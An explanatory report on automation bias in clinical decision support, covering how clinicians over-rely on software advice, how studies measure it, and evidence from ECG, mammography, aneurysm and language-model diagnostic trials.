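# Automation bias in clinical decision support and the manufacturer's duty to disclose it

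## What is automation bias, and where does it arise in clinical software?

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. Psychologists began to study it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. In medicine, it arises with clinical decision support (CDS), which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. CDS tends to improve clinicians' decisions, but some of its output is wrong, and a clinician who relies on it too heavily can make a mistake they would have avoided without it.

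*Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) describes an experiment at City University London built around 20 fictional cases for general practitioners (GPs) and a simulated decision-support program. The user read a case, entered a prescription, saw the program's advice and then entered a final prescription. In six cases the advice was deliberately wrong. Six people piloted the study: two clinicians, a pharmacist, two informatics experts and an academic. One of them chose fluoxetine for a patient with depression, then switched when the program recommended duloxetine, the planted wrong answer. The tester later described "a very real sense of falling for the automation bias".

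The 26 GPs in the main study switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 27 of 520 prescriptions, or about one in six of the 156 cases where the advice was wrong. They also switched from a wrong answer to a right one 68 times, and the share of correct prescriptions rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. These rates are rough because the sample was small and hard to recruit (a mailing agency emailed about 3,000 GPs to find most of it). Much of the difficulty of the subject comes from the fact that the same program improved the GPs' prescribing overall and led them into new errors.

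### Terms

The switch to duloxetine is a commission error, which means following wrong advice. An omission error is a failure to notice or act because the system gave no prompt, for example when a prescriber lets an excessive dose through because no warning appeared. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A GP who ignored Goddard's program completely would have made no commission errors, but would also have missed every correction it offered.

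PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in a patient-safety magazine, describes a commission error that harmed an elderly patient admitted to hospital with new seizures. The doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, an anticonvulsant, but a member of the pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in the order-entry system. That evening a nurse noticed that the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet disagreed with the medication record, where a colleague had written the correct drug by hand. The nurse believed the screen. By morning the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow heart rate. The cabinet was only displaying a wrongly entered order, so this is not decision support in the usual sense, but the nurse reasoned the same way the GPs did.

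Researchers do not all define automation bias the same way. In the original aviation work, a commission error meant following the machine without checking other available information, or despite that information. Goddard's glossary includes any case in which a user follows wrong advice. By that looser definition, a doctor who did not know the answer and would have got it wrong anyway still commits the error. Goddard therefore treats the "negative consultation", in which a user has the right answer before the advice and a wrong one after it, as the clearest sign of the bias.

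Several neighbouring problems are easy to confuse with it:

- **Complacency** is a failure to monitor. The user checks the technology less often, or less carefully, because they expect it to be right. The nurse in the Dilantin case was not complacent in this sense, having looked at both sources and seen the conflict. In practice the two overlap, above all in omission errors.
- **Anchoring** is the pull of whatever figure or diagnosis a person meets first, including one in a colleague's referral letter. Software can anchor a clinician by showing its answer early. Automation bias adds the extra credit that people give to a machine: Goddard cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants were predisposed to trust an automated aid over a human one.
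- **Alert fatigue** runs the other way. Clinicians who have seen too many irrelevant warnings dismiss a useful one, which Goddard calls an error of dismissal.
- **Loss of skill** is slower, and would still show with the software switched off. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, an article on human control of medical AI, separates the decay of skills that clinicians once had from "never-skilling", in which early-career clinicians do not acquire them at all. Automation bias can affect a fully competent doctor on the first day with a new tool. Lost skill probably makes it worse, since it leaves the doctor less able to recognise a bad recommendation.

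### From the cockpit to the clinic

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists working with NASA, developed the idea of automation bias as airliners gained more computers that calculated routes and diagnosed faults. With colleagues, they tested professional pilots in simulated flights and defined automation bias by the errors that result from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that the pilot uses the cue as a shortcut instead of looking for further information.

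Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, tested whether people monitor instruments less carefully when an automated aid monitors them too. In a simplified flight task, 80 undergraduates tracked a target with a joystick while monitoring gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this half that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and all but one student followed at least one. But the group with the aid still responded correctly to more of the 100 events overall (88.7 against 83.7).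 Goddard later found the same mixture of benefit and harm among GPs.

The participants were students using a joystick, with little at stake, so their error rates can't be applied directly to doctors. Still, students who faced the same events without the aid rarely made omission errors, which shows that these errors are more than ordinary lapses of attention.

Researchers were late to study automation bias in medicine. Goddard's thesis includes a systematic review, published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt in 2012, that found very few studies designed to measure the bias in clinicians. Most of the evidence came from research on other questions. In four studies that recorded answers before and after advice, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Goddard also pooled four healthcare studies that compared clinicians who received erroneous computer output with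 clinicians who did not, and found that the erroneous output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

People often quote the 26% figure without saying what it covers. Three of the four pooled studies were about reading electrocardiograms (ECGs, tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and they account for 87% of the statistical weight. The fourth, which is less closely related, compared nurses checking computer-generated and handwritten infusion orders. The 26% is also a relative increase over an already high error rate. Clinicians made the error on 231 of 427 opportunities with the faulty output and on 172 of 407 without it. The cases were hard, and many of the mistakes would have happened without a computer.

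### Why clinicians follow wrong advice

The simplest explanation for automation bias is that accepting a recommendation takes a click, which is less effort than going back to the scan or the notes to check it. In *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, an interview study in cancer care, one participant described reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision instead of trusting their own assessment". Only a few of the participants reported this, and they were describing colleagues, so it is weak evidence of how common the habit is.

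Lack of effort cannot explain the Dilantin nurse's error, because the nurse had already found the discrepancy. According to Skitka's report, people may make commission errors because they never look for other information or because they see it and discount it. A prompt to check the record would help someone who had not looked, but it would have done little for this nurse.

Discounting points towards misjudged trust. On this account, people weigh their trust in the system against confidence in their own answer, and go wrong when they trust the system more than it deserves. Goddard's results partly fit. GPs who trusted the simulator changed their prescriptions more often, and GPs were less confident in the prescriptions they changed than in those they kept. But the trust people report does not fully explain their errors. Four GPs called the simulator unreliable, yet all four changed some answers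 after seeing its advice, two of them from right to wrong. Skitka's students also made errors by following the aid, even though they underrated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Attention also matters. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are near the end of a shift. The effect of reliability is a problem for manufacturers because making a tool more accurate can leave its users worse at spotting the errors that remain. The evidence on workload is mixed. Goddard's review cites several papers that link heavier workloads to over-reliance, and one in which harder trials made participants inspect the data more closely. She had planned to test time pressure on the GPs herself, but dropped the condition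 when too few volunteered.

The last proposed mechanism is diffused responsibility, in which people feel less answerable for a decision once a machine has a share in it. Two studies in Goddard's review found that holding people accountable made them more vigilant. In a third, external accountability made no difference, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. That could simply mean that careful people tend to feel responsible.

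### The tools, and when the clinician sees their output

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of this software as medical devices, and its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives examples that range from programs that measure a suspected nodule on a scan to reminders about preventive care. Automation bias depends a good deal on whether the clinician has already formed a view when the output appears.

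Image analysis software marks or grades suspicious areas on an X-ray, scan or pathology slide. Some hospitals show the radiologist these marks from the start, and others show them only after an unaided reading.

ECG software usually interprets the tracing before a physician does, and the physician then confirms or edits the written interpretation that comes with it. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, an analysis of 159,630 ECGs, found that physicians changed about 30% of the reports. Those with under 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, compared with 41.5% for those with 16 to 23 years and 28.4% for those with more than 36 years. Accepting a report is not in itself automation bias, since most of the accepted reports may have been correct.

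The Swedish study *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covers 988 primary-care patients in whom ECG software had diagnosed one of these two rhythm disorders. The diagnosis was false in 89. Physicians did not correct 36 of the false diagnoses, and 12 patients received unnecessary anticoagulants, which carry a risk of bleeding. The study was retrospective and has no record of what the physicians would have concluded from the tracing alone, so some of the 36 may reflect difficult ECGs more than deference to the software.

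Risk scores and alerts work in the background. The program reads the patient's record and shows a number, or interrupts with a warning when the number passes a threshold. Most of the time nothing appears, and clinicians can take that as a sign that the patient is fine. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating a missing alert or a low score as active reassurance. Drug-interaction checks raise the same problem later, after the prescriber has picked a drug. A false warning then has to overcome a decision already made, while a missing warning lets a bad order go through unchallenged.

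Assistants built on large language models are the newest kind of clinical decision support. A clinician can consult one at any stage, before or after forming an opinion, and it answers in fluent prose. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent written recommendation reduces the effort clinicians put into coming up with an alternative, and so makes uncritical acceptance more likely. A randomised trial cited in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* found that physicians show automation bias with these models. *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, calls it plausible that they show more of it than with older software, but found no study that had tested this directly.

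Some products now go beyond advice. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, sort clinical AI into five levels. At the first level the software informs, at the second it advises, and at the third it prepares an order or other action that a clinician must approve for that patient. At the top two it acts without case-by-case approval. Automation bias is a problem only at the first three levels, because at the top two no clinician judges the individual case. The risk looks especially high at the third, since the clinician's remaining task is to approve something already complete.

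### Who is involved

This report refers to four parties. The manufacturer, called the provider in EU AI law, is the company legally responsible for the product on the market. It decides how the advice looks, how confident it sounds and when it appears. The deployer is the hospital, practice or health system that puts the tool into use, and it controls staffing, training and local rules. The clinician makes the decision and usually signs for it. The regulator decides what the manufacturer must show before sale and report afterwards, although US law excludes some decision support from the regulator's authority.

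*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* gives the example of a junior doctor assessing a patient with chest pain in a busy emergency department. She consults an AI system because she is following the department's guideline, and she trusts it partly because of what others have told her about its performance. If its advice is wrong and she follows it, the manufacturer, the department and the doctor have each contributed to the mistake.

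People disagree about what a manufacturer should have to disclose to users and regulators about automation bias because the error needs both a product that gives wrong advice and a person who accepts it. The manufacturer can blame the hospital's working conditions, and the hospital can reply that only the manufacturer has tested how users respond. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) find in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that EU law requires the provider to enable awareness of automation bias, even though some of its causes lie in the deployer's organisation and the individual user.

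## How can a study tell automation bias from useful reliance?

Researchers can't measure automation bias just by counting how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because clinicians would get some cases wrong even without the software. They need to compare what clinicians decide with and without the software on the cases where it is wrong. A clinician can read a scan for the first time only once, so every study design has to approximate one of the two decisions.

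### Study designs

Companies that make image-analysis software usually test it in a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several clinicians, called readers, judge the same set of past cases with and without the software. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that marks suspicious areas on scans, describes the method. The researchers collect cases and establish the correct diagnosis for each. In the first session, a reader judges half of the cases with the software and half without. At least four weeks later, to give the reader time to forget the images, the reader judges the first half without the software and the second half with it. If every reader judges every case, the study is "fully crossed", which gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

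This design can reveal automation bias, but only if the researchers report both readings separately for the cases where the software was wrong. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026), 13 US physicians read 750 images twice, 28 days apart, and did much better with the software. The software disagreed with the reference diagnosis in 12% of cases. When it missed an abnormality, the physicians agreed with it 70% of the time. But the same physicians missed 46% of all abnormalities when they worked unaided, and the paper doesn't give their unaided accuracy on the images that the software got wrong. Those images were probably harder than average, so it's impossible to tell how many of the misses the software caused.

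The gap between sessions also causes problems. Radiologists don't always give the same answer to the same image, so a reader who was right in the unaided session and wrong in the aided one may have changed their answer for reasons unrelated to the aid. These fluctuations tend to cancel out in averages, but they make individual changes hard to interpret. Participants also drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a labelling study with a 28-day gap, 17 of 68 people did not attend the second session.

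A sequential study removes the gap. The clinician answers, sees the advice and answers again straight away, as the GPs did in Goddard's experiment, and the researchers count the switches in each direction. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance in many fields and found this design in 20 of them. (Novices were the participants in 20 of the 22 as well, so little of that literature is about experts.)

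The drawback is that clinicians may do better on the second answer just because they spent longer on the case. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of data from 227 radiologists, notes this problem for the 35 who got AI assistance while reviewing the same cases again. Clinicians may also hold back on the first answer because they know that help is coming, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. The FDA guidance suggests withholding the software on a random fraction of cases and telling clinicians which ones only after they give their first answer.

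Asking for a first answer can also change how people treat the advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings alongside the image, and eight had to record their own findings first. These eight later revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, though they had initially disagreed with the AI on well over a thousand. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnosis, they scored 66% when the AI was wrong, against 62% for the group that saw its output from the start. That difference is small for a study of this size, but it is in the expected direction. A sequential study may therefore understate automation bias in a product that shows its output immediately. It will also miss clinicians who search less carefully because the software is on, because everyone in the study searches before the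 advice appears.

In a parallel randomised trial, clinicians are randomly assigned to different kinds of help, and nobody sees a case twice. The trial can run in a working clinic. It needs more clinicians than the other designs, because the groups may differ in ability, and it can't show whether a clinician changed an answer after seeing the advice. How to interpret the result also depends on what the comparison group receives. In *Trust or Verify?*, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) registered a trial in which both groups of doctors would get advice from the language model GPT-4o on six written cases, with errors planted in three of them for one group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group with planted errors scored 14 points lower. But no group worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with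 the absence of good advice. Suppose doctors score 75% alone, 90% with right advice and 75% with wrong advice, because they ignore it. The trial would show a 15-point gap on the cases with planted errors, even though the wrong advice had misled nobody.

That trial was also a seeded-error study, meaning that the researchers made some of the advice wrong on purpose. Any of the designs above can include seeded errors. In the experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion*, Dratsch and colleagues made up all of the output. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* used boxes drawn by hand on chest X-rays to imitate software of a chosen accuracy. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision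 Making in Radiology* (2024) used a real model's output, with cases picked so that the model was wrong on a third of them.

Seeding a study with wrong advice guarantees enough of it to analyse. When researchers invent the output, they can also show right advice to some readers and wrong advice to others on the same case, so case difficulty can't explain a difference between the two groups' answers. But they can't learn this way how often the real product errs. The FDA guidance recommends against choosing cases by how the device performed on them. That makes sense for estimating overall accuracy, but it means that an ordinary reader study of a good product will include few wrong outputs.

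### Measures of reliance

AI-wrong accuracy is clinicians' accuracy on only those cases where the software's advice is wrong. It works with any study design, but it must be compared with the clinicians' unaided accuracy. A score of 40% is alarming if the same clinicians score 62% without the software, but an improvement if they score 30%.

A sequential study gives more detail because it records the first answer. Raees and Papangelis set out the eight possible sequences:

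| First answer | Advice | Final answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Advice misled the clinician |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Clinician rightly resisted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Advice corrected the clinician |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Clinician missed a correction |
| Right | Right | Right | Influence unknown |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Influence unknown |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Clinician abandoned a shared right answer |
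| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Clinician recovered despite the advice |

The two switching rates are calculated from the top four rows. The right-to-wrong rate is the share of right first answers that clinicians give up after wrong advice. The wrong-to-right rate is the share of wrong first answers that they correct after right advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed almost the same pair in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), under the names "relative self-reliance" (100% minus the right-to-wrong rate) and "relative AI reliance" (the wrong-to-right rate).

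A published rate depends on which cases it is calculated from. The rate for Goddard's GPs, about one in six, is a share of all the cases where the advice was wrong. It would be higher as a share of only those cases that the GPs initially got right.

Researchers disagree about the row in which all three entries are wrong. Older measures count it as over-reliance. Schemmer's leave it out because nobody can infer reliance when the person and the software agreed from the start, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out.

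Agreement and override rates are much easier for hospitals and manufacturers to collect, because they require neither a first answer nor a correct diagnosis. Agreement is the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the override rate is the share that don't. Neither can separate good reliance from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no cases and a person who accepts seven of its ten recommendations. Agreement is 70% whichever seven the person accepts. If they are the seven right ones, all ten decisions are right, but if they are the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four decisions are right.

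When disease is rare, high agreement may also be weak evidence that readers relied on the AI. The veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues matched the AI on about 90% of findings, but the AI had flagged only 11% of the possible findings, so in most matches neither had reported anything.

A high override rate can be a good sign. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* lists 86 occasions on which most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, and they were right on 76 of them. This result doesn't rule out automation bias, because the list omits the occasions when most of them accepted a wrong output.

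Combined scores can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised a score for "appropriate reliance" by two to four points, but participants were no better at overriding wrong advice.

Results also depend on which decision the researchers score. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* covers trainee doctors who graded breast images and then chose how to manage each patient. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate, which a study that scored only the grades would have missed.

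Clinicians also defer to colleagues, so a study can check whether deference is specific to machines by comparing responses to AI advice with responses to a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* looked at radiologists giving a second opinion on mammograms. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms.

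### A worked example

Suppose a tool is right on 90% of cases, and clinicians perform as follows with and without it:

| | AI right (90% of cases) | AI wrong (10% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| Aided accuracy | 95% | 40% | 89.5% |
| Change, in points | +13 | −22 | +9.5 |

The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a 9.5-point gain in overall accuracy. In 1,000 cases, clinicians get 117 more right where the advice is right and 22 fewer right where it is wrong. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how serious the 22 new mistakes are, which overall accuracy doesn't measure.

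The gain also depends on how accurate the tool is. If *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then:

overall change in points = 13*p* − 22(1 − *p*)

This reaches zero when *p* = 22/(13 + 22), or about 63%. For any tool, the break-even accuracy is the loss on AI-wrong cases divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on AI-right cases. With the rates above, a tool that is right 80% of the time adds 6 points, and one that is right 60% of the time subtracts 1 point. Software is sometimes that inaccurate. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested radiographers with a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital examinations in their experiment, or 57%.

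The aided clinicians in the example also do slightly worse than the tool alone (89.5% against 90%). Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed six clinical settings and found that in all of them assisted clinicians did better than unaided ones but worse than the model alone. That could suggest that clinicians should rely on the tool more. But if the cases in the example are yes-or-no questions, the aided clinicians reject right advice in 4.5% of all cases and accept wrong advice in 6%, which could equally suggest that they should rely on it less.

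Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published research and attribute it to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. A clinician with no strong view of a case may be sensible to follow a tool that is usually right, even when its advice turns out to be wrong. They define reliance as how often a person sides with the AI when the two disagree. They distinguish the loss caused by siding with the AI too often or too seldom from the loss caused by siding with it in the wrong cases. Deferring more often but indiscriminately would gain the clinicians in the example half a point at most. To do much better, they would have to recognise which advice to reject.

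The 63% threshold applies at a new hospital if clinicians there respond to right and wrong advice as the study's participants did. They may not, partly because people adjust to how good the software seems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on poor ones. If staff notice that a tool is performing poorly, they will probably rely on it less, and both the 13-point gain and the 22-point loss will shrink. If they don't notice, the threshold still applies, and a tool below it makes their decisions worse.

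The mix of errors also changes with how common the disease is. Suppose software catches 70% of abnormal scans and correctly clears 95% of normal ones. At a site where one patient in ten has the disease, it is right 92.5% of the time, and 40% of its errors are misses. At a site where half of the patients have the disease, it is right 82.5% of the time, and 86% of its errors are misses. Clinicians who are good at dismissing false alarms but poor at spotting what the software missed would have a lower AI-wrong accuracy at the second site, even though the software and their skills were the same.

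### Limits

Good software is rarely wrong, so a study has few cases that show how clinicians respond to wrong advice. A tool that is right 90% of the time gives wrong advice on about 20 cases in a set of 200. If a clinician gets eight of those 20 right, or 40%, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 60%. Narrowing that to five points either side would take about 370 wrong-advice cases, or 3,700 cases in all. Adding readers helps only to a degree because they all judge the same 20 cases, and studies often have few readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a systematic review, found a median of six per study.

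Seeding errors solves the shortage but distorts the result in other ways. The advice was wrong for 30% of Dratsch's last 40 mammograms and for half of the cases in one arm of the GPT-4o trial. Clinicians who see that many errors may become suspicious, in which case the study understates the bias that a product with few errors would cause. Planted errors may also be more obvious than real ones, which would have the same effect. Seeding can also overstate the bias, and there's no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. Real software probably fails most on ambiguous images, where clinicians' unaided accuracy is already low, so wrong advice has fewer correct answers to spoil. An error planted in an easy case can spoil an answer that the clinician would almost certainly have got right.

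Participants also know that they are in a study and that no patient depends on their answer. The FDA guidance warns that this can change how they read, and that an unusually high number of abnormal cases can tip them off. In the fetal ultrasound study, a third of the images had an abnormality. Some may be more careful than at work, and others less. Researchers can at least hide what they are measuring. The three radiologists in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* knew that a device was recording their eye movements, but not why.

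Finally, the reference diagnosis may be wrong. Fogliato and colleagues used a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists, who agreed only weakly with each other, and Rainey and colleagues used the consensus of three to five written reports. Even small errors in the reference matter a great deal. If the AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and the reference is wrong on a random 5%, the study will count the AI as wrong in 14% of cases, although it was right in about a third of those. If a clinician accepted the AI's correct advice in one of these cases, the study would record a commission error.

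If the experts who set the reference saw the software's output first, they may have adopted some of its mistakes, and those cases would be missing from the AI-wrong group. A biopsy or later follow-up is more reliable, but researchers often have neither for patients whom everyone judged healthy, and those patients would include anyone whose disease everyone missed.

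## How far does AI advice pull clinicians off course?

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led a GPT-4o trial in Pakistan with doctors who should have been hard to mislead. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they chose, a recommendation from GPT-4o on each case. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

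Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% for doctors given error-free advice and 73.3% for those whose advice contained planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider, at 18.3 percentage points (10.0 to 26.6), on a separate score for the doctor's first-choice diagnosis. On that score, according to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 marks, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one none.

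The 14-point figure is an average over six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the cases with planted errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the gap among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points. These are rough estimates, because doctors who chose to look may differ from those who didn't. Part of the gap also reflects the good advice that the comparison group received, so it overstates the harm from the errors. Scores varied much more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), which would make sense if the errors ruined some answers and didn't affect others.

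An earlier trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), found almost the opposite problem. Doctors with access to a language model showed no significant improvement in diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so the doctors who had it must have left a lot of good advice unused. The advice may have had more influence in Pakistan because Qazi's doctors could open a finished recommendation, whereas the doctors in the earlier trial had to question the chatbot themselves.

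### Wrong ECG readings and mammogram grades

Researchers studied how doctors respond to wrong computer output long before language models existed. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) at teaching conferences each took a handout from a concealed stack, heard a short case description, interpreted an ECG and chose a treatment. Everyone saw the same ECG, but some handouts included a wrong computer interpretation that cited acute ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle), while the others included no interpretation.

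The wrong reading had no significant effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG, but it did affect the treatment they recommended. Of the residents who saw it, 30% recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore the heart's blood supply, compared with 10% of the others. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischaemia, the shares were 54% with the computer's reading and 25% without it. So the computer's reading seems to have made residents more willing to act on a conclusion they would have reached anyway. Missing out on good advice could explain the gap in Qazi's trial, but it can't explain this one, because the comparison group had no computer advice. But the study used only one ECG, and another might have produced a much larger or smaller effect.

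AI advice could change treatment without changing the diagnosis, because a doctor who feels surer of a diagnosis may well treat it more aggressively. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms with AI and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a grade, they said they had overlooked a finding about as often as they said they trusted the AI more than their own judgement. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason they gave.

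Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger gap between right and wrong advice in their experiment with made-up AI suggestions. The radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The share of images that the radiologists graded correctly was:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
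|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience made a clear difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the most experienced readers graded fewer than half of the images correctly. In the Radiological Society of North America's news item *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, Dratsch calls it "surprising" that the AI's judgements affected even highly experienced radiologists.

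The radiologists saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how they would have graded the same images alone. Reviews such as *Augmentation or erosion* still describe these results as a fall in accuracy, from about 80% to about 20% for the least experienced readers. If those readers would have graded 60% of the images correctly without help, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40.

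The result also depends on how strictly a study scores the grades. A radiologist who gives a 5 instead of a 4 has chosen the wrong category, although both grades normally lead to a biopsy. The breast-imaging simulation in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* grouped the grades by what would happen to the patient, which avoided this problem.

### Smaller and mixed effects

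Other experiments have found smaller effects. In the radiography experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants gained 13.4 points of accuracy when the AI was right and lost 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 and lost 9.6. Their overall accuracy still rose by 4.4 points, even though the model was often wrong. All participants answered once before seeing the AI's output, which probably made them harder to sway than Dratsch's radiologists, who saw the suggestion from the start.

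*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* reports a study in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, the inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune. It includes the unaided comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked, so it gives better evidence that the AI caused the inexperienced readers' mistakes.

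*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a larger simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below its baseline. The review also reports that correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as probable. That figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or lower.

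*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, reports similar findings from other specialties. In pathology, a deep-learning assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. With chest X-rays, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. The review notes that nobody has run a comparable experiment with sonographers during live scanning. Sonographers choose which images to capture, so an error could affect what the scan records as well as how it is read.

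Most of these studies measure commission errors, because a researcher can easily plant a wrong suggestion and count who follows it. Omission errors are harder to isolate. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a Swedish reader study, provides some indirect evidence about them. With AI support, the radiologists' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell by 7%, while their specificity (the share of healthy women they correctly cleared) rose by 28%. They may have taken a low AI score as reassurance and dismissed findings they would otherwise have followed up, or they may just have become stricter about what to flag. Totals for the whole set of images are consistent with both explanations.

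### What makes the effect larger or smaller

Researchers have studied experience more than any other factor. Inexperienced readers were the most easily misled in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and Rainey's students lost twice as much from wrong advice as participants overall. Dratsch and colleagues also measured how far readers followed the AI when it suggested too high a grade. The mean bias score was 4.0 for inexperienced readers, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for the most experienced.

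Inexperienced clinicians often also have the most to gain from AI advice. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of software that looks for collapsed lungs, cites a Taiwanese reader study in which the most junior readers improved most with AI. A hospital that kept juniors from using such tools would protect them from bad advice but also deny them good advice, which helps them more than it helps senior clinicians.

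The findings on experts conflict. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did far worse with wrong suggestions than with right ones, and the chest X-ray results also extended to experts, but the most experienced aneurysm readers didn't change their ratings. So few readers took part in the aneurysm study that chance could explain its result. The form of the advice may also matter. An expert can inspect the spot marked on a scan and dismiss the mark, but a wrong grade for a whole mammogram is harder to check because the expert isn't told which feature led to it.

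Senior doctors can lack expertise in the task an AI tool supports. In the pneumothorax study, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI. They were senior doctors, but reading X-rays isn't their specialty. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise groups non-specialists with junior trainees as most often agreeing with wrong output. A hospital can't assume that its consultants are safe from automation bias when they use a tool outside their specialty.

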